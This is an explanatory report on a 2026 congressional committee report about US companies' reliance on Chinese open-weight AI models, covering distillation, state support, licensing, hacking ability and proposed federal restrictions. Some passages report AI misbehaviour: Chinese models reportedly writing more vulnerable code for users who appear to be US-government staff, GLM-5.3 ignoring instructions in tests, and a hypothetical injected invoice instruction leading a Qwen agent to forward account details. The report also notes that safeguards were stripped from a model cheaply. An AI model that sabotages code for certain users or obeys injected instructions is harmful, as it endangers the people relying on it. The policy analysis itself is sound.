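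The best argument that American companies depend on Chinese models is that they have no American alternative that is as capable and as inexpensive. A company that tires of Kimi can switch to GLM or Qwen, perhaps in a few days, but it will still be using a Chinese model. If one Chinese developer raised its prices, it would lose users to the others. If all of them raised prices or stopped publishing new weights at once, American companies would have to use a weaker American model or a more expensive closed one. Because the developers compete with one another, they would probably act together only if the Chinese government ordered them to.

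### American answers and American data

The third finding is that much of China's "apparent progress" rests on abilities taken from American models through distillation, and that American firms also help supply Chinese developers with training data. The committees based the distillation claim on the September advisory from three US security agencies. *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the advisory called the Chinese developers' tactics "aggressive, malicious, and targeted". The committees' word "much" is a little more cautious than the agencies' wording, which went beyond the public evidence by calling distillation the "core" of the developers' strategy.

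Data-labeling firms pay people to produce the examples that developers use to train AI models. An accountant might work through a hundred tax problems step by step, or a programmer might compare two answers from a model and mark the better one. American firms earn about $500 million a year selling such data to Chinese AI developers, according to a Forbes report. The committees cited this figure without confirming it and urged scrutiny of the sales.

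If the figure is roughly right, it complicates the accusation of copying. Buying worked examples from a willing American seller is very different from collecting Claude's answers through thousands of false accounts. Large purchases would also mean that Chinese developers pay for considerable human expertise, so less of their progress would depend on answers taken from American models. The sales still support the committees' broader point that American companies have helped build their own competition.

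Neither practice explains why the developers give their models away. Moonshot could have trained Kimi on Claude's answers and kept the weights private, as OpenAI and Anthropic do with their best models. Distillation may make free release more affordable by lowering training costs, but it would do the same for a company that only wanted attention and customers.

### Whether Beijing planned the dependence

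In the fourth finding, the committees call open-weight distribution "a deliberate PRC strategy to expand global dependence", say that state policy and capital support it, and add that "the monetization phase has begun". They give this finding about seven pages, more than any other, and the chairmen set out much of the evidence in their foreword.

The joint report says that China's State Council, the country's cabinet, has directed the construction of an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". This is good evidence that the government encourages open releases and wants foreigners to use them. But many governments want their industries to have international influence, and the phrase does not mention dependence.

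Researchers at a state academy were more explicit. They described China's approach as a combination of cheap technology exports and "high-stickiness ecosystem binding", which the chairmen interpret as a way to create lasting dependence. Such binding usually means that customers build so much around a product that leaving it becomes expensive. The researchers may have been describing official policy, recommending a policy or interpreting what companies were already doing. Academics at state institutions publish many strategic proposals, which a government need not adopt. The passage would be much stronger evidence of government strategy if officials had used it to decide what to fund.

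Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies found the overall account convincing. He told Smalley that China is more limited in the most advanced models, so its leaders have used the "traditional Chinese model of state policy and capital" to spread China's open models and kill competition.

**State money.** The chairmen write that leading Chinese developers are running heavy losses with help from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidized computing power. Such support could let a developer charge less than its American competitors for years, then raise its prices if they stopped competing.

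Losses alone do not show that this is happening, because a young AI company can lose money on research while making a profit on each customer. DeepSeek, for example, does not appear to have sold tokens below cost. State money may still have paid for some of the research or computing behind such models, while American developers have to fund theirs in other ways.

Open weights also make it harder to raise prices later. If Moonshot charged too much for its next model, any American company could keep running an older Kimi for the cost of chips and electricity. The old model would gradually become less attractive, especially for programming, where companies want the latest abilities, but it might remain good enough for years for simpler tasks such as summarizing support calls.

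**Licenses.** There is fairly solid evidence that some developers have started to charge. Moonshot requires larger hosting companies to negotiate a separate agreement for Kimi K3. *为什么说开放权重是AI创新的引擎？* (李, 2026) reports that MiniMax set a similar threshold for its M3. DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2, by contrast, came with the MIT license, which lets anyone use, modify and sell software with almost no conditions.

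In July, Goldman Sachs still described charging cloud platforms as something Chinese developers could do (Dina, 2026, *China's open AI models may start charging, Goldman says*). The new terms mainly affect companies that host models for others. An American company that uses Kimi K3 through such a host might pay a little more, while one that uses a model under an MIT license would see no change. New terms on a later release would not normally stop a company from using a version it had already downloaded.

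李 offers an ordinary commercial explanation. The database makers MongoDB and Elasticsearch also began with generous licenses and tightened them after cloud companies made money from their free software. Moonshot has the same reason to want a share of what American hosts earn from Kimi. The word "phase" suggests a plan from the start to charge companies once they were dependent, but the licenses would look the same if Moonshot had only later noticed that other companies were profiting from its work.

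The chairmen also mention reports that Beijing has considered restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models. This is the clearest way Beijing could use American companies' dependence against them. But if it stopped new releases, it would also stop the spread of Chinese models and give American developers a chance to win customers back.

Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the Chinese government has not yet decided how to balance openness against control. In a July speech, Xi said that "we must" encourage open source and openness, which some observers took as a firm commitment to open weights. Webster notes that Xi next spoke about being aware of risk and keeping AI secure and controllable. China's main regulation on generative AI likewise puts equal emphasis on development and security.

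If Webster is right, Beijing supports open releases for now but may stop, whereas the committees describe a settled strategy. The two accounts could both be partly right, because a government can welcome the influence that open models bring without having decided how long to allow them.

Intent may also matter less than the committees' headline implies. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) argues in a June report that wide adoption of Chinese AI gives the Communist Party leverage "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger". A company that could not easily replace a Chinese model would have the same problem whether officials had planned for this dependence in 2023 or noticed the opportunity last month.

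The public evidence therefore supports a more modest version of the finding, that the Chinese government encourages open models, helps to fund their developers and hopes to gain influence from them. There is much less public evidence that it coordinated low prices, free weights and later charges to trap foreign companies. The report's annex on state support and the classified annex may add to the case.

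### Chinese models' hacking ability

The fifth finding is that the risks are growing as Chinese models become more capable, and that the models' behavior can differ in ways ordinary tests may miss. The committees supported the point about behavior with the research that found insecure code after politically sensitive prompts. Their newer evidence is about hacking, and most of it concerns one model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3.

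Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August. The company said it had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). It rated 1,097 of them as medium to high severity, and some were about 40 years old. GLM-5.3 reportedly beat Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a test that uses real-world security problems, but it did worse than Western models on other security and coding tests.

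On September 17, CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model released so far. As recently as July, UK AISI and CAISI had found that Moonshot's new Kimi K3 was much weaker at hacking than other leading models.

Anthropic published its own analysis, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), on September 29. It compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months earlier. Mythos Preview was the first model that could build sophisticated attacks on software from start to finish without human help. Anthropic gave it only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Fasano and colleagues concluded that GLM-5.3 was also strong at building complete attacks, that Z.ai had released it to everyone without meaningful safeguards, and that defenders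 could benefit from it too.

The chairmen cite this analysis in their foreword but attribute it only to "an American frontier AI developer". Naming Anthropic would have helped readers, because the company competes with Z.ai and has a commercial interest in showing that its own models are safer. CAISI has no such interest, but it ranked GLM-5.3 only against other open-weight models, so its ranking does not by itself confirm that GLM-5.3 matches Mythos Preview.

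The results of a third test were more modest. Irregular, an AI security research firm, had GLM-5.3 attempt 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. It completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That count doesn't show how often the model failed at those three. In separate tests it repeatedly ignored instructions, which should worry a company that wants to use it for ordinary work.

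The chairmen conclude that nobody can still assume Chinese models are "safely six months behind the American frontier" in critical areas, particularly cybersecurity. Measured by time alone, this is doubtful. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so the lag was under six months if the two models are equally capable. But Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that the research group Epoch AI estimates GLM-5.3 matches the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Epoch's average gap for general abilities is only about four months, as Mozilla notes, so by these estimates open models are further behind in hacking than in most other areas.

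The chairmen's point about the word "safely" is stronger. A six-month lag offers little protection if the best models could already do serious damage six months ago. CNAS similarly argues for judging Chinese systems by what they can do, not just by how far behind they are. A model that can break into a hospital's old software is a danger to that hospital even if a better American model exists.

The lack of safeguards makes this worse, though people can cheaply remove safeguards from any open-weight model. The committees want American developers to offer open-weight models that can compete with Chinese ones, but an American model as good at hacking as GLM-5.3 would give criminals much the same help.

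The chairmen call South Korea "an early warning". Over several days in late September and early October, an attacker breached several of the country's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports the chairmen cite, the attacker used an open-source AI tool for penetration testing, which means trying to break into a system to find its weaknesses. Developers in China made the tool, which ran on a DeepSeek model.

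The breaches are a serious example of the danger, and they involved neither GLM-5.3 nor any ability that only the latest models have. They do not support the charge of dependence, because a bank can be attacked with a DeepSeek model without ever having used one.

The committees also looked at Chinese military purchasing. In a July tender for a cyber training facility, the People's Liberation Army asked bidders to integrate DeepSeek, IANS reported. Another military project needed models from four Chinese companies to work on an isolated network. The committees said large American companies were using some of the same model families.

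The tenders show that the Chinese military finds these models useful and is preparing to use them in cyber training. This is not evidence that the copies in American companies are dangerous, because the military can download public weights just as Airbnb can. American use could help the military indirectly if it gave the developers money or data to improve their models. But Airbnb and DoorDash said they had paid the developers nothing, and companies that run the weights in the United States do not normally send the developers their data.

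## The restrictions and other measures the report recommends

Smalley counts twelve recommendations in the joint report. The main restrictions would apply to federal agencies, companies doing federal contract work, and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, such as running a power grid. The committees did not call for a general ban on Chinese models. Most of the other measures would support American models, help buyers learn which models they are using, or discourage the copying of American ones.

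A committee report has no legal force, so Congress would have to enact the restrictions or the executive branch would have to impose them under its existing powers.

The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee arranged the recommendations under five headings:

| Heading | Approximate length | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| Build the American Alternative | 1 page | American open-weight models |
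| Know What Is Running | 3 pages | Tracing the models inside products |
| Share Threat Information and Strengthen Defenses | 5 pages | Security |
| Impose Costs on Illicit Extraction | 1 page | Unauthorized distillation |
| Set Durable Rules and Work with Allies | 1 page | Lasting rules and foreign cooperation |

The restrictions and the testing of Chinese models are probably in the section on defenses, the longest of the five. The report has only about a page on American models, although the committees said the lack of a competitive American model was a main reason companies use Chinese ones.

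### Federal agencies and their contractors

The committees want to bar Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, with what Bot Mutiny describes as a narrow waiver process. In the headline of their release, listed on the House Homeland Security Committee's *Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection* page, the chairmen urge "removal" of the models. Agencies would apparently have to remove models they already use and stop acquiring new ones.

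The Select Committee had suggested similar measures in its April 2025 report on DeepSeek, according to Gizmodo's *U.S. House Panel Says China's DeepSeek AI Is a 'Profound Threat'*. The government has since adopted parts of them, mostly only for DeepSeek.

The Pentagon's ban came first. AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions* calls section 1532 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 the first US statutory ban on specific foreign AI products. According to ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws, what is apparently the same provision gave the Pentagon 30 days to order the removal of DeepSeek's models from its systems and bars contractors from using them on Pentagon contracts without a waiver. The defense secretary can grant waivers case by case for research, evaluation, national security testing, counterterrorism and mission-critical work, provided that steps are taken to reduce the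 risk.

The provision may cover companies other than DeepSeek, because the summary also mentions companies on certain government lists. If these include the lists that name Alibaba and Z.ai, Pentagon contractors may already be barred from using Qwen or GLM on defense work.

On October 19, 2026, the Department of Homeland Security ordered all federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's technology from their IT systems, according to the House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). The order named only DeepSeek, so agencies could still use Kimi or Qwen. Moolenaar welcomed the order and said his No Adversarial AI Act would go further by banning all AI models from foreign adversaries.

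Moolenaar introduced that bill in June 2025 with Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the Select Committee's top Democrat. ThePrint's *US lawmakers propose to introduce 'No Adversarial AI Act'* describes plans for a version in each chamber. MeriTalk reported that an agency wanting an exception would need approval from Congress and the White House budget office. That sounds much harder to get than a Pentagon waiver. The bill had not passed when Moolenaar mentioned it in October.

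The joint report's proposal is broader than the two existing bans. It covers every Chinese developer, as Moolenaar's bill would, and applies to civilian agencies' contractors as well as Pentagon contractors.

### Critical infrastructure and other private companies

The restriction on critical infrastructure would affect more private businesses, because private companies own most American power plants, pipelines and banks, and many of them do no federal contract work. The committees limited it to high-risk functions. A water company could presumably let Qwen answer questions about bills but not control the pumps that add chlorine. Many uses fall in between, such as reading maintenance records and suggesting which valve to inspect first.

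The definition of "high-risk" matters because the federal government's list of critical infrastructure sectors is broad and has long included hotels and restaurants. A ban covering every function in every sector could therefore affect businesses similar to Airbnb and DoorDash.

Outside these areas, a private company could keep using Chinese models. Airbnb could keep Qwen in customer support, and DoorDash could keep Kimi in its code reviewer, as long as neither company used the models for federal work. A startup could also send its customers' messages to DeepSeek's own API, which would expose far more data than the uses Airbnb described to the committees.

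### Building American models

On the day the report came out, the chairmen urged the Trump administration to give American developers of open-weight models access to federal computing resources, according to The Jerusalem Post. They also wanted the president to direct agencies to use those developers' products, and thought this would give private companies more confidence in the products.

Federal computing power would make training cheaper. Government purchases would help developers earn the money back, which is a harder problem. A developer that publishes its weights has to compete with every hosting company that downloads them, but an agency could pay the developer to host, adapt or support the model. Airbnb would want a model that is as good as Qwen and as cheap to run, and neither measure guarantees one.

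Some members of Congress had already proposed legislation along these lines. Policy Soup's *H.R. 10152 (119th)* (2026) lists a Republican bill, introduced on August 27, that would direct the Commerce Secretary to support the adoption and use of American open models. It went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. In early September, The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) described legislation, possibly the same bill, that would also publicize the risks of Chinese models.

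American companies are also releasing open-weight models without a federal program. On December 1, eleven days after the report, Amazon released Ergo and pitched it as an American alternative to Chinese models, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). Ergo passed 65% of tasks on Amazon's own coding test, compared with 85% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, but cost a tenth as much. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on two coding tests. Ergo seems to offer the low price companies want, but programmers who need the best open-weight model would still have a reason to choose Kimi.

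People could strip the safeguards from a strong American open-weight model, as they can from Chinese ones. According to Bot Mutiny, the joint report puts the cost of doing this to Z.ai's newest model at about $4,400. The model's refusal rate fell from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%. Chinese developers could also download the American model and build on it without needing fraudulent accounts. This is a serious risk only if the model can do something like break into a bank, rather than just summarize support calls.

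### Finding out what companies are running

A provenance standard would set out what developers should record about a model, such as its base model, its training data and who modified it. An AI bill of materials would list the models, data and software in a particular product. According to IANS, the committees want the bill of materials to help buyers identify those models and trace their origins.

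Software companies already use similar lists. In December 2021, researchers disclosed a serious flaw in Log4j, a free component inside thousands of products, and many companies spent weeks working out which of their systems contained it. If someone found a backdoor in Kimi K2.5, users of other companies' AI products would likewise have to work out whether those products contained the model. With a bill of materials for Composer 2, Cursor's customers could see immediately that they were affected.

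Two days before the joint report, Reuters reported in *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) that the Treasury Department and the White House science office had discussed a blunter form of disclosure, which would make companies such as Airbnb post their use of Chinese models on their websites. Officials hoped to discourage use without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea was gaining support within the administration.

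Moolenaar called disclosure an important step in managing the risks, according to Yam News, while the Chinese embassy objected to politicizing trade and technology. The website notice would put public pressure on companies that the committees' restrictions would not cover. It would also give readers less information than a bill of materials could, because a notice such as "we use Qwen" doesn't show which version a company runs, what the model does or who can read the data.

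The committees also want the government to test Chinese models systematically. CAISI has published five reports on them since January 2025, according to an August CNAS commentary. Regular testing would be more useful if CAISI published its results soon after each release, while companies were still deciding whether to adopt the model. The testing also has to cover modified versions, since a company's fine-tuning can change how a model behaves.

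Threat sharing would help with problems that appear only after companies start using a model. Suppose a bank discovers that a hidden instruction in an invoice makes its Qwen agent forward account details. If the bank quickly alerts the government and other companies, they can block similar invoices.

### Penalties for copying

The heading on "illicit extraction" concerns Chinese developers' use of American models' answers, so a company that only runs Kimi would not be the obvious target. The committees also urged scrutiny of American firms that sell labeled training data to Chinese developers.

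Representative Bill Huizenga had proposed sanctions in April. According to Bloomberg Government's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026), his draft would require the government to identify Chinese and Russian entities that improperly copy American models, then consider adding them to the Commerce Department's blacklist or using the president's emergency economic powers against them.

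Sanctions that punish Moonshot for copying could still indirectly restrict American companies' use of its models, even if those companies have no connection to the government. For instance, the sanctions could block the license that large hosts need for Kimi K3.

### A contractor with a Chinese model in its coding tool

Suppose a company called Hartwell Software maintains the appointment system for a federal health agency and builds a website for a supermarket chain. Its programmers use an AI coding tool on both projects. The tool's developer fine-tuned Kimi K2.5 and sells the result under its own name, much as Anysphere did with Composer 2.

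A full disclosure would name the coding tool, its model, the base model and Moonshot, and state who modified the model and where it runs. Hartwell probably knows only the names of the tool and its model, and would have to ask the toolmaker for the rest.

An ordinary bill of materials might not reveal the use of Kimi. The programmers used Kimi to write the appointment system but delivered only the code, so the system contains no AI model, and even an accurate list of its components would not mention Moonshot. To find out about the model, the agency would also have to ask which tools Hartwell used.

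A ban on Chinese models in "contract work" would most naturally cover the coding tool. Hartwell's programmers would have to stop using the model on the agency's code, and a waiver seems unlikely if an American model could do the job. If the tool lets users choose among models, they might only need to change a setting and pay more. They could still use Kimi for the supermarket.

Congress could also choose a stricter rule, as it did with Huawei. Section 889 of the 2019 defense authorization act generally stops agencies from contracting with a company that uses Huawei equipment as a substantial or essential part of any system, even one unrelated to the company's government work. Under a similar rule for AI, Hartwell would have to stop using Kimi on the supermarket project too.

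A ban on models doesn't obviously require anyone to remove the model-written code already in the appointment system. But the agency might want to review that code for security, because Booz Allen found that some Chinese models wrote more vulnerable code for users who appeared to be from the US government.

The toolmaker has more to replace than Hartwell does. To keep its federal customers, it would have to choose another base model, repeat its fine-tuning and test the new version. It might instead keep its Kimi-based model for private customers and sell a separate version to contractors, but then it would have to maintain two products.

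All of this depends on the toolmaker knowing what it used and answering honestly. The developer who identified Kimi in Cursor's traffic relied on a label, which a company could easily change. A contract could require the toolmaker to certify its answer and penalize false answers, but the agency would still need some way to detect them.

A cryptographic hash wouldn't help, because the fine-tuned file no longer matches the one Moonshot published. A specialist with both the toolmaker's weights and Moonshot's could compare them, since a lightly modified model usually stays close to its base. But Hartwell would not normally have the toolmaker's weights, because it uses the model over the internet.

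The toolmaker might not know either, because it could have downloaded its base model from someone who had merged and renamed several others. A provenance standard adopted now would not supply the missing records for all the Qwen derivatives that Luong described on Hugging Face.

Tracing gets even harder if a developer trains an American model on text generated by a Chinese one. That model contains no Chinese weights, but it may have acquired some of the Chinese model's behavior. One example is Inkling, the American open-weight model that Thinking Machines fine-tuned partly on text generated by Kimi. Including such models in the ban would deprive contractors of one of the few American alternatives, while exempting them could let some of the behavior that worries the committees pass into models they regard as American.

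### How far the Huawei comparison holds

The chairmen compare Chinese models with network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. In 2012 the House intelligence committee warned that the equipment threatened American networks, but carriers, mostly small and rural, kept buying it because it was affordable and worked. Congress eventually funded a $5 billion program to replace the equipment but did not provide the full amount until December 2024.

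The comparison with rural phone companies is fair in some respects. Airbnb and DoorDash are much richer, but they had similar reasons to choose a cheap product that worked. A company saves money immediately, while any danger to national security falls mostly on other people. The product also becomes harder to remove as the company builds more around it.

Model files are also harder to find than network equipment, as the chairmen point out. A carrier can check which of its towers have Huawei radios, but a large company might have copies of Qwen on dozens of servers under several names, and downloads don't pass through customs.

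But a model is usually much easier to replace once someone finds it. A carrier replacing equipment has to buy new radios and send crews up its towers while keeping phone service running. DoorDash said it could move most of its uses of Chinese models to other models almost immediately, and its hardest case would take up to six months. The chairmen write that replacing models can take months, whereas removing equipment takes years and costs billions. They warned of "another costly rip and replace effort", but DoorDash's account gives little reason to expect one on that scale. The cost could grow if companies spend the next five years building Chinese models into systems that are difficult to change.

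Another difference is that network equipment needs maintenance and software updates, often from its manufacturer, and each update is an opportunity to add something harmful. Moonshot has no such continuing access to a copy of Kimi on an American server. Any hidden behavior would have to be in the weights the American company downloaded or in a new version it installed later.

The equipment program also did not require American replacements; carriers could buy from Ericsson of Sweden or Nokia of Finland. The committees' interest in working with allies might lead to a similar arrangement for AI, since companies such as France's Mistral also publish open-weight models.

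The chairmen's other example is DJI, the Chinese drone maker. American police departments, farmers and power companies had come to rely on DJI before the federal government moved in December 2025 to restrict new foreign-made drone models and components. A similar rule for AI would let companies keep the Chinese models they already have but stop them from adopting new ones.

### Supporters, critics and the next Congress

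Mark Montgomery, who thought the report important, told Smalley that companies and utilities will "ignore security and safety issues in pursuit of a lower front end cost". If he is right, labels and warnings alone will not stop a power company from doing so. Airbnb's choice of American servers suggests that at least some companies pay attention to security, although Airbnb also had its own interest in keeping customers' data private.

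Senator Tom Cotton has argued for banning agencies and contractors from using Chinese AI, partly because "auditing produces limited assurances", according to Semafor's *Republican urges Trump administration to ban Chinese AI for contractors*. An article in War on the Rocks also says that no certification can guarantee a model has no backdoor, but it favors making companies that host or publish open-weight models partly responsible for the harm they cause.

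In *America's NIMBY Problem*, published by the Hudson Institute, Sobolik goes much further than the committees and urges the administration to consider banning Chinese open-weight models altogether. He notes that distillation is difficult to track as it happens, so penalties for copying might not be enough. A general ban would raise constitutional and enforcement problems that the committees' narrower proposals largely avoid.

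Much of the industry's opposition dates from July and August, when a broad ban seemed possible. Lawfare reported that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organizations warned against broad restrictions on open models. The Atlantic Council wanted the government to secure the open-source ecosystem, "not sever parts of it", and to apply the law evenly to different technologies. Another War on the Rocks article argued that the government could punish large-scale copying under existing law while supporting open-source software.

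These objections are weaker against a rule for federal contractors, because the government routinely sets stricter conditions for its suppliers than for everyone else. But industry groups have continued to press lawmakers since the report. *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reported on December 2 that the Business Software Alliance had cited lower costs among the benefits of open-weight models across the economy.

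Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027. Bills that have not become law by then expire, so supporters of the No Adversarial AI Act would have to reintroduce it. The House would also have to renew the Select Committee, whose current mandate covers only the 119th Congress. Garbarino and Moolenaar will no longer set the committees' agendas, and neither committee's top Democrat signed the letters that began the investigation.

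The new majority may have other priorities. Chamber of Progress, a technology policy coalition, hopes Democrats will focus more on consumer protection and access to the benefits of technology (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*). Disclosure could fit that agenda, since customers might reasonably want to know which model processes their messages.

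The federal restriction probably has the best chance of becoming law. Krishnamoorthi's support for the No Adversarial AI Act shows that some Democrats like the idea, and Congress has already banned DeepSeek at the Pentagon through an annual defense authorization act. President Trump would still have to sign any new law. He spoke warmly of China after meeting Xi in November, but his administration had ordered DeepSeek out of civilian agencies a month earlier. A law about the government's own computers would also be easier for him to accept than one restricting which AI models companies like Airbnb can use.
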